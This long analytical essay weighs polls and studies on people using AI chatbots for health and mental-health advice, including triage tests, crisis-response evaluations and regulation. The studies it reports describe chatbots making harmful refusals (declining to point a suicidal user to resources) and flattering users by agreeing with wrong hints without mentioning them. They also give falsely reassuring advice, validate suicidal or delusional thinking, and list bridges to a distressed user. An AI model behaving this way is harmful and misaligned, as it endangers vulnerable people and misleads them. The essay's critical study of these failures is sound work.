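People who ask a chatbot about a symptom because it is free or fast may still see a doctor afterward, and several pollsters have asked whether they do. The answers are self-reported, but people can more easily remember skipping an appointment than predict which of two hypothetical clinics they would choose.

### Skipped visits

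In late 2025, Gallup and West Health surveyed people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days. The two organizations asked whether, in that time, respondents had skipped seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of the AI's answers. West Health reported that 14% had done so and that 84% "still saw a healthcare provider".

The 84% are almost certainly the people who didn't skip a visit, whether or not they saw a provider. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the full question, and its only answers are yes and no. A healthy person who asked a chatbot about protein and had no reason to see a doctor that month would have answered no. It would also be surprising if 84% of any large group of adults, many of them young, had seen a provider within 30 days.

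West Health and Gallup project the 14% to about 14 million adults, which doesn't seem to fit their headline estimate that a quarter of adults, or just over 66 million people, have used AI for health. Fourteen percent of 66 million is about 9 million. Raynes and Maese repeat both estimates in Gallup's article and don't explain the discrepancy.

The likely explanation is that the 14% has a larger base than the headline suggests. Gallup put the skipped-visit question to 2,407 of its 5,660 respondents, or 43%, which is far more than a quarter. Another page of results points the same way. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* lists seven topics and gives the share of all respondents who had asked AI about each in the past 30 days, while West Health's release gives shares of recent users for most of the same topics. Nutrition or exercise came to 24%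 of all respondents and 59% of recent users, so recent users must make up about

0.24/0.59 ≈ 0.41,

or 41% of adults. The other topics give results between 39% and 42%. Forty percent of roughly 265 million adults is 106 million, and 14% of that is about 15 million, which is close to the published figure.

Oddly, more people reported using AI for health in the past month (40%) than reported ever using it for health (25%). The 25% presumably comes from one general question, and the 40% counts anyone who said yes to at least one topic on a list. The same difference probably explains the gap between Pew's two figures for 2026. Journalists could not have known this. An Associated Press story carried by PBS (2026) says a quarter of adults had used AI for health in the past 30 days, and readers cannot reproduce the 14 million from that number.

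On the larger base, about 5% of American adults skipped a visit in a given month because of something an AI told them. The base also affects Gallup's other results. For example, the 18% of recent users who were too embarrassed to talk to a person are about 7% of adults on the larger base, but less than 5% on a base of 25%.

The question probably misses some people who use AI in place of care. The Associated Press story describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections instead of calling her doctor. If she would only have phoned, she could truthfully say she hadn't skipped a visit. The question also leaves out visits that people made because of AI. There must have been some, since 22% of recent users told Gallup that AI had helped them identify a health issue earlier. The poll doesn't count these visits, so it can't show whether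 AI reduces visits overall.

### Missing follow-up

KFF asked people who had consulted AI whether they later followed up with a professional. Among those who had used it for physical health, 58% had followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% had followed up with a mental health professional, but that result comes from only 234 people and has a margin of error of eight percentage points.

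About 12% of all adults had used AI for physical health in the past year without following up, and about 9% had done so for mental health. These figures are higher than Gallup's 5% partly because they cover a year instead of a month, but mostly because KFF did not ask whether people would otherwise have seen anyone. Someone who asks what a normal resting heart rate is, for example, doesn't need an appointment. Sixteen percent of adults, or about 55% of those who used AI for physical health, had used it to help decide whether to seek medical care. Many of the others may never have been thinking of a visit, so it would be wrong to report the 42% as people who replaced their doctor with AI.

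People also skip follow-up with a doctor when they get health information from sources other than AI. In a separate KFF poll, only 36% of people who get health information from social media said they usually check with a doctor afterwards.

KFF also reported that 21% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health and not followed up with a professional, about twice the share among older adults. For mental health it was 16%, more than twice the share among people aged 50 and over. These shares are higher partly because young adults use AI more. Of the 36% of young adults who had used AI for physical health, about 58% did not follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages. Of the 28% who had used it for mental health, about 57% did not, almost the same as the figure for all users. The age gap for mental health therefore exists because more young people use AI, not because young users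 are less likely than older users to follow up.

### Replacing care or reaching people who had none

People who use AI for emotional support tend to have worse mental health than people who don't. Among the American panel members in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, those with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support every week, after adjustment for age, income and other differences.

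*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* surveyed 584 adults who use generative AI and found that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or advice on coping. The share was 47.0% among those in severe distress, and distress predicted this use better than any other factor measured. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes what is presumably the same study, by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues. The "users" in that title are people who already use generative AI. If the same share applied to chatbot users in the United States, where about half of adults use chatbots, about 15% of all adults would have used AI this way, close to KFF's 16%.

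A one-time survey can't show whether chatbots keep distressed people away from therapists. Suppose a survey finds 100 distressed people who use a chatbot, 40 of whom are in therapy. Perhaps 60 were in therapy a year earlier, and 20 left because the chatbot seemed good enough. Or perhaps the same 40 were in therapy all along, and the chatbot was the first support the other 60 ever had. The survey result would be the same in both cases.

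Asking about help-seeking in the same survey wouldn't remove the ambiguity. People with more symptoms usually seek help more often, so if AI users had more symptoms but sought help only as often as everyone else, they would seem to be seeking less help than expected. The chatbot might have satisfied people who would otherwise have booked an appointment, or the people who turn to chatbots might be those who would never have booked one anyway, because of cost or shame.

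Only half of those with mental health needs receive treatment, which leaves many people a chatbot could reach, according to Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026). Yu led a survey of 1,727 young people, which found that almost one in five used AI for mental health advice, up from one in eight a year earlier. Most of those users had told neither a parent nor a physician, so a clinic's records are unlikely to show how many of its young patients also use a chatbot, or how many stopped coming because of one.

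### The Syracuse survey

One way around the problem is to ask people what changed. Michiko Ueda of Syracuse University and colleagues did this in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, with the panel members whose reported weekly use of AI looked too high compared with the figures from the Essen clinic. The invitation mentioned mental health but not AI, so it shouldn't have especially attracted AI enthusiasts. The researchers asked 511 people who used AI for support, and who had seen a mental health professional at some point, whether they had seen professionals more or less often since they began using AI.

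| Group | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asked | 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| Seeing a professional now | 172 | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24% | 61% | 15% |

Heavy users were those who talked to AI about their mental health every day, or for long sessions on several days a week.

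The top row is the most useful, and it shows twice as many people going less often as going more often. The next two rows are easy to misread. More current clients had increased their visits than had cut them, but this doesn't show that AI and therapy go well together, because anyone who gave up therapy for a chatbot is counted in the row below. The row for past clients is misleading in the opposite direction, because it includes people whose treatment happened to end, or whose insurance ran out, around the time they started using AI. Ueda and colleagues call these "perceived changes" and draw no conclusion about cause.

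The same question applies to the heavy users. AI may have drawn them away from counselling, or they may have begun talking to it for hours because they had lost their counsellor.

Of the 638 survey respondents who used AI for support at least weekly, most had seen a professional at some point, and 127 (20%) never had. Weekly use was less common among people who had never seen a professional (24%) than among those who had (40%), though people who never sought care may have needed less support. *Is AI Replacing Human Mental Health Professionals?* (Ueda, 2025), a short brief on the survey, describes the whole group as using AI "more than once a week", but the survey counted anyone who used it on at least one day a week, and two thirds of the users used it on only one or two.

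Respondents also rated how they would feel about seeking help from a professional and from AI. For an ordinary mental health concern, professionals scored 1.7 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the 56 heavy users rated the two about equally (5.6 for AI and 5.3 for a professional). They may use AI heavily because they like it, or they may have come to like it by using it. Finding out which would take an experiment in which researchers decide who uses AI and for what.

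### A month of daily conversations

In Shi and colleagues' study of five-minute chats with strangers and AIs, people rated AI support above human support only if they had asked for it. The team also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which participants talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes every day. The team randomly assigned participants to a personal group, which received daily prompts about their own lives, a non-personal group, which received prompts about other subjects, or an open-ended group, which could talk about anything. The team also varied whether ChatGPT answered in text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, mostly for reasons unrelated to preference.

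At the start and end of the study, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick one or more of four options, which were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference. The table shows the share who picked AI and the share who picked a human.

| Conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
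|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The shares in each row add up to more than 100% because some people chose both. In the personal group, at least 14% chose both at the start and at least 15% at the end. The 43.2% who would talk to an AI about personal matters therefore include many who would also talk to a person. Even after a month, far more people in this group chose a human than chose AI.

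The non-personal group also used ChatGPT daily for four weeks, but their preferences hardly changed, so neither familiarity with the software nor that month's news can explain the personal group's shift. Support for AI rose 12.8 points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group, and support for a human fell 8.8 points more.

The trial's main weakness is that Shi and colleagues analysed only 981 (39%) of the 2,539 people they enrolled. They excluded people who missed too many daily tasks, barely used the chatbot or skipped a survey, all after the trial had begun. Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if the people who leave each group are similar, and they may not have been. On the first day, 31.6% of the personal group already chose AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance would produce a gap that large only about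 once in a thousand trials. One possible reason is that people who disliked telling ChatGPT about their private lives gave up, leaving the personal group with those who minded it least.

After adjusting for each person's initial preference, the odds of choosing AI at the end were still three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. This makes a real effect likely, but the result applies to people willing to confide in a chatbot for a month. Those who quit might have become less likely to choose AI.

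It is less clear which part of the conversations changed people's preferences. By an automated count, emotional support made up 43% of the conversations in the personal group and about 10% in the open-ended group, yet the share choosing AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group (9.5 points) as in the personal group (11.6 points). Participants were more likely to choose AI at the end if the chatbot had often validated their feelings or if they had often shared their problems. The trial did not assign those behaviours at random, though, and people who are starting to like a chatbot probably tell it more.

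### Preference as a product of use

Shi and colleagues ran two live experiments with 944 people, which let them compare what participants expected with what they experienced. People who wanted to talk to an AI expected a human stranger to be much more judgmental than an AI (by almost two points on a seven-point scale) but only slightly more supportive. People who wanted a human expected the human to be much more supportive and no more judgmental. These expectations probably explain why the two groups rated equally empathetic AI messages so differently.

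A five-minute chat with the AI changed people's expectations of it. Afterward, those who had wanted a human thought it was as supportive as those who had wanted an AI had expected it to be.

At the end of the experiments, participants also chose a partner for their next emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The researchers take this as evidence that using AI increases the preference for it, but their counts suggest that more of the change was towards humans. Before the chat, 358 of the 529 people who went on to talk to the AI (68%) had wanted an AI, as had 258 of the 415 who went on to talk to a human (62%). Preference for AI therefore rose by about two points in the AI group and fell by almost 17 in the human group. The wording of the question changed slightly, from "another participant" before the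 chat to "a human stranger" after it, but that can hardly explain so large a shift.

The most likely reason is that people had expected strangers to judge them and found that they didn't. Participants rated their human partner 1.23 points less judgmental after the chat than before. The partners were untrained strangers who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57. People who had asked for a human also got less emotional support than they had expected. Even so, many who had wanted an AI changed their minds after the chat.

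Together, the two kinds of experiment suggest that people's preferences depend partly on whether they have recently talked to a person or a chatbot. KFF's poll could not show whether people who use AI for health trust it more because they have used it. The month-long trial makes it likely that some of their trust does come from use, at least for personal matters. A rise in the share of people who prefer AI would also be weak evidence that AI had become better than clinicians, because the share could rise simply as more people confided in chatbots. Similarly, people who talk to a chatbot only because they can't get an appointment may later tell a pollster that they prefer it.

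Not all use has this effect. The non-personal group in the trial didn't change, and neither did the hip replacement patients in Berlin, who got medical information from a chatbot during a single meeting with a doctor present. Participants in Shi's studies only said whom they would choose, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't track whom people actually turned to.

### Records of real choices

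To observe a revealed preference between AI and a clinician, researchers would need to record which one patients choose when both are available at a similar price and with a similar wait. None of the surveys and experiments above does this. Such records are hard to find, which fits Hutnyan's remark that medicine knows almost nothing about how patients use general-purpose chatbots. The useful numbers would be uptake, the share of people offered a service who start using it, and drop-out, the share who start and then leave.

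Trials that compare a chatbot with human therapy usually don't measure which one patients prefer. PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* describes research comparing a chatbot with face-to-face group therapy by Anat Shoshani, a professor at Reichman University in Israel and chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. Shoshani told The Jerusalem Post that the size of the effect on anxiety was surprising and that the AI had no significant effect on post-traumatic stress. These findings are about symptoms, and a patient who improves with a chatbot may still want a therapist. Dropping out of group therapy doesn't necessarily show a preference for the chatbot either, since a patient may leave because of the meeting time.

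In the 28-day trial, 1,394 of the 1,911 people who completed the opening survey finished the four weeks. The other 27% dropped out, although the task took only five minutes a day and came with daily reminders. The trial had no matching group who talked to a person every day, so we can't tell whether that drop-out rate is high.

The Syracuse survey comes closest to letting respondents choose among sources of help. They picked up to three they usually turn to with a mental health concern, from a list that included family, friends, professionals and AI. About 60% picked family, 58% friends, 19% generative AI and 6% a mental health chatbot. Yet 35% of the same people used AI for support every week, so many evidently use it regularly without counting it among their main sources of help. The percentages for family and friends must be the shares who put each anywhere in their top three, although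 the paper's abstract describes nearly 60% as turning "first" to family and friends. Both can't be the first choice of more than half the sample.

Keeping a human available can be difficult even in a well-run experiment. In Shi's live studies, if the software couldn't find a human partner within three minutes, it moved the participant to the AI before announcing who the partner would be.

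## What preference cannot show about safety

Even if a clinic recorded whether patients chose a chatbot or a nurse when both were free and available at once, the records would show what those patients preferred, but not whether the ones who picked the chatbot got good advice. Patients can judge whether an answer was quick, kind and sensible. To judge whether it was right, they would have to know what a good clinician would have said, and people mostly ask because they don't know that. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI voices in self-diagnosis, adds that lay users aren't trained to weigh possible diagnoses against each other, so they have little independent basis for checking a recommendation and are easily swayed by it.

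Omissions are the hardest mistakes to notice. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that a reader may catch a false statement because it contradicts something else they know, but an answer that describes a drug's benefits and leaves out a dangerous interaction gives no sign that anything is missing. The same is true of a question the chatbot never asked. Someone whose calf hurts after a long car journey may get a clear, friendly reply about pulled muscles and rate it highly, without learning that a doctor would have asked about recent travel because of the risk of a blood clot.

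People can rate a medical answer highly even when it is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. Inaccurate AI answers scored about as well as the doctors' for validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and participants were about as willing to act on them. Accurate AI answers clearly beat the doctors' on most measures, so accuracy probably had some effect on the ratings, but not enough to steer people away from wrong answers.

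In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a Reddit medical forum. The physicians rated the models differently on accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians judged them more accurate and complete, but they put more trust in Gemini's answers when those were more accurate. Ten lay raters, with an average age of about 25, are too few to settle how often popularity and accuracy diverge, but these results give no reason to expect popular answers to be accurate.

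### The unsafe advice that users notice

In a late 2025 survey by West Health and Gallup, 11% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said it had recommended information or advice they believed was unsafe. If these recent users make up about 41% of adults, as Gallup's figures by topic imply, that is between 4% and 5% of all adults in a month.

The 11% covers only advice that users considered unsafe. Some of that advice may have been sound, since an ordinary instruction can alarm a patient. It excludes bad advice that seemed sensible, and the worst cases are the least likely to appear in a poll. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* that patients may not realise a reply was dangerous until they have acted on it, and that after a catastrophe nobody is likely to search the patient's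 chat history.

Draelos and colleagues measured unsafe advice without relying on patients' judgment. Between September and December 2024 they put 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as how to treat a baby's high fever, to four free chatbots. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had answered marked a reply unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient. They marked 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies unsafe, and 13% each for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama. The paper's examples of unsafe advice include giving salty broth for an illness, which could harm a week-old baby.

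A person who asked three such questions in a month would have had a chance of at least one unsafe answer of

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

at the lowest of these rates, and 1 − 0.87³ ≈ 34% at the highest. Both are above 11%. The comparison is rough, because the test left out questions that only ask for information, a single physician judged each question, and the people in Gallup's poll were using newer models a year later. It does suggest that the true share who received unsafe advice could be well above the share who noticed it.

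### Diagnosis with a real person typing

Testing a chatbot on its own can also give too favourable a picture. In an Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

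In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop mostly to what people typed, which was often incomplete or misleading. If so, a chatbot that asked better questions should do better, and their experiment supports this. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five AI agents built on Gemini, assigned at random. One agent let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four were set up to get more information before settling on a diagnosis. Among people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the four interviewing agents were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Their top five suggestions included the reported diagnosis in roughly three quarters of cases.

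Doctors who read the same conversations did worse than the AI. They couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone, though, so the result doesn't show that the AI would beat a doctor in a consultation. Nearly all the researchers work at Google, which makes both Gemini and Fitbit. Even in this favourable test, about a quarter of people got a list of five possible diagnoses that left out the reported one, and they had no way of knowing it was missing.

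Newer consumer models, by default, can still give advice before getting basic information from the patient. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with a vague message, such as one from a person who is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. On 28 July 2026 they ran the cases on OpenAI's current chat model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the first replies asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. The patient in that case had diabetes and had skipped insulin, which can be fatal.

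A short instruction to ask about urgency first reduced the number of such runs from 9 to none. Even with that instruction, only one of the three models asked about illness or medicines at the start of the vomiting case. The models did better when danger was obvious. When the opening message mentioned chest pain, all three began with emergency warning signs and questions, and when a patient announced a risky plan, such as sleeping it off, they corrected it in 8 of 9 runs without any instruction. Hua and colleagues chose the cases to expose the problem, so 9 in 12 isn't an estimate of how often it happens. But a patient who read the first few lines about bland food, felt reassured and closed the app would probably have been satisfied.

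### Tests of triage

In early 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as a stroke. When relatives or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

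The 51.6% is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only four cases, two of asthma and two of a diabetic emergency, each written in 16 versions, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the original version of those cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing only the wording and how the model had to answer.

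| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original test wording | One letter from A to D | 17% |
| Original test wording | Ordinary prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Ordinary prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter from A to D | 21% |

The prose answers were less alarming than 50% suggests. Every failed answer was still classed as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and most of those on the diabetic case told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high. A physician reviewed 23 of the models' answers, a sample that deliberately included hard cases, and rated 20 as safe. Across all 60 test cases, three fifths of the prose answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The safety of such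 an answer depends on whether the patient does so, which a single-message test can't measure.

Newer models do well on clear-cut cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 50 written cases in Chinese, three times each, on 15 August 2026. For the 25 emergencies, GPT-5.6 Sol and three Chinese systems recommended an emergency department every time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 93% of the time. Of the 900 answers, 89% recommended the right level of care. But urologists found a dangerous error, one that could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment, in 3.1% of answers, and a major error in another 6.2%. The cases were complete and tidily written, which Bean's experiment suggests helps chatbots a lot.

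Other tests find models too cautious. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 OpenAI models 45 real cases from an online community, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better on average. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, tested in January 2026, got 217 of 450 answers wrong, or 48%, and in all but one of those it recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the test is a weak measure of how often models miss them.

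Ratings are a poor guide to whether a chatbot's advice is too cautious or too reassuring. Unnecessary caution leads to a visit the patient didn't need, and they may complain about it. Unwarranted reassurance is pleasant to read and may earn a good rating even when it does the most harm. How often bad advice causes harm also depends on whether people follow it, and *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that the evidence on this comes largely from what people say they intend to do.

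### Replies to people in crisis

A person who is suicidal or losing touch with reality is especially badly placed to judge a reply, because one that agrees with them may feel the most supportive. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of what good therapy requires from ten clinical guidelines and manuals, then tested models including GPT-4o against part of it. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. Larger and newer models had the same faults. Draelos and colleagues describe an exchange in which a user wrote that they had just lost their job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, and GPT-4o said it was sorry and listed some.

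A chatbot can also fail by refusing too much. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), RAND Corporation researchers found in 2025 that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were largely consistent on questions of very high and very low risk but varied on those of intermediate risk. ChatGPT wouldn't recommend online resources for someone who had been having suicidal thoughts, and Gemini wouldn't give a national statistic. The primer warns that such tests describe models at one moment, and that companies may have fixed some of the faults by the time the results are published.

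Results from late 2026 suggest that explicit crises are now the easier ones for chatbots to handle. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) scored chatbots on simulated conversations with distressed teenagers. Telling the models to take account of the user's age cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But when the teenager only hinted at suicide, the models still failed 52% of the time, and they gave way more often on medication, diagnosis and substance misuse when the teenager pushed back.

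*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) followed longer conversations, also simulated. In one run with a fictional teenage girl, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk at her first message. Later, Gemini 3.1 Pro described her wish to escape as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, without referring her to anyone. Grok 4.3 gave her crisis lines but also validated the suicidal thoughts. These examples come from a single run, so they can't rank the four models. The paper uses them to argue that a warm reply can itself cause harm, by deepening dependence and making suicidal thoughts seem normal, so a test that rewards warmth would score it as a success.

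The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07%, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this, since many of these people would have been ill anyway. But with so many users, even a low failure rate can affect many people.

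OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of test conversations about suicide, according to DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site. If it failed at the same rate in ordinary use, with one such conversation per person, about 108,000 people a week would get a substandard reply. The true number may be much lower, because companies tend to test on hard cases. OpenAI also graded its own product, estimating that the update cut undesirable replies about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies by 65%, while the outside experts it consulted put GPT-5's improvement at 39%.

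### Dependence, agreement and privacy

Some harms build up over many conversations, even if the user enjoys each one. Dependence is the clearest example, because a person who depends on a chatbot will tend to score highly on any measure of preference for it. In the 28-day trial with ChatGPT, people who talked about their own lives became more willing to confide in an AI, which a pollster would count as growing preference.

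In the American Psychological Association's 2026 survey of psychologists, more than a third of those whose patients used AI for therapy or companionship said these patients had some level of dependence on it, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Fifteen percent reported patients who had developed delusional thinking associated with AI use.

These are again shares of psychologists, not of patients. If every psychologist had 20 patients who used chatbots this way, and 15% of psychologists had seen one such case, the rate among those patients would be under 1%. Like the clinic surveys, the reports leave out people whom a chatbot helped enough that they didn't seek care. Psychologists also can't easily tell whether a chatbot caused a delusion or the patient already had it. They have a stake in the answer, since chatbots compete with them and the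 association runs a programme that rates digital mental health tools. The reports could still be accurate, and a psychologist may be the first person to notice a delusion that the patient doesn't recognise as one. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional attachment or reliance. It announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

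Chatbots can also agree with users' false beliefs. Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, told Scientific American that chatbots' tendency to go along with the user is the opposite of what a clinician would do. Afolabi and colleagues measured a version of this by adding a wrong hint to 100 medical exam questions. ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Without hints, the three answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, so a reader would have seen only a confident argument for the wrong answer.

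The hint in that test stated outright which option was correct, which is stronger than a patient's remark that it's probably nothing. Hua's newer models also resisted most of the dangerous plans that patients announced. So the exam result probably overstates how often a worried patient can talk a current chatbot into a mistake. But it does show why users learn little from feeling that a chatbot understood their problem, if the chatbot was working from their own guess.

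Users also can't see a loss of privacy during a conversation. Two chats can look identical while one company deletes the transcript and the other keeps it. In the United States, the federal health privacy law HIPAA binds clinics and insurers, but generally not the company behind a chatbot that someone opens on their own phone. Many of the people who told KFF they had entered test results or doctors' notes into a chatbot were worried about privacy, so their use isn't good evidence that they thought it was safe.

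### The case for chatbots

Without chatbots, many people would have no care at all, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge even though they oppose AI therapists. For these people, a chatbot is worth using if it is better than a search engine, a friend or nothing, even if it is worse than a therapist. This is a strong argument against banning chatbots, but it doesn't show that they meet that standard, and Bean's participants did no better with one than with their usual sources. The argument also applies to fewer people than its supporters sometimes imply, because most users don't say that they lacked an alternative.

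Anecdotal evidence is mixed. Draelos and colleagues list reports that ChatGPT helped identify a boy's spinal cord disorder and sent a man to hospital in time to save his life, and one that it falsely reassured an elderly man during a temporary stroke.

The best evidence of benefit comes from a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College trained on purpose-written mental health dialogues. After four weeks, participants who had used it had fewer symptoms of several common conditions than participants on a waiting list. According to Moore and colleagues, the team screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, used a second AI model to detect crises, and had clinicians review every message and correct unsafe ones. The trial therefore shows that a supervised, purpose-built chatbot can reduce symptoms more than waiting does. It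 didn't compare Therabot with a therapist, and its result doesn't extend to unsupervised general-purpose chatbots or to the people it excluded. The study of Kai.ai's chatbot did compare it with human-led group therapy, but the company's chief psychologist led the study.

Clinicians make mistakes too. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of simulated consultations when working alone and 75% with an AI assistant. This is a good reason not to compare chatbots with a perfect doctor, and it supports giving doctors AI tools, but the patients in that study still had a doctor. Doctors also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Fraile Navarro's team had a physician look again at 15 disputed triage answers, the physician's own judgment matched the official answer in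 only 6.

Patients are no better at spotting a doctor's missed diagnosis than a chatbot's, so high satisfaction with doctors isn't evidence of safety either. Medicine relies on other checks, such as licensing, audits, follow-up appointments and malpractice claims. Someone using a general-purpose chatbot at home has few of these checks, even where the chatbot's error rate is similar to a doctor's.

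### How regulators have responded

In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from providing therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, though therapists may use AI for supporting tasks. Nevada had already prohibited companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. Laws like these govern what companies sell as therapy, so they largely don't apply when someone confides in ChatGPT.

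The Food and Drug Administration decides whether to regulate a product as a medical device mainly by what its maker says it is for. A company that claims its chatbot treats depression generally needs the agency's authorisation, while a general-purpose chatbot offered without such a claim usually falls outside the agency's rules, however many people use it for depression. The agency had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its advisers met to discuss the subject in November 2025.

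In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system can issue some prescriptions without a clinician's review, according to *蓋洛普最新民調* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Gallup's poll about AI decisions in health care. In that poll, people's trust in AI to choose medicines dropped sharply if no physician was involved.
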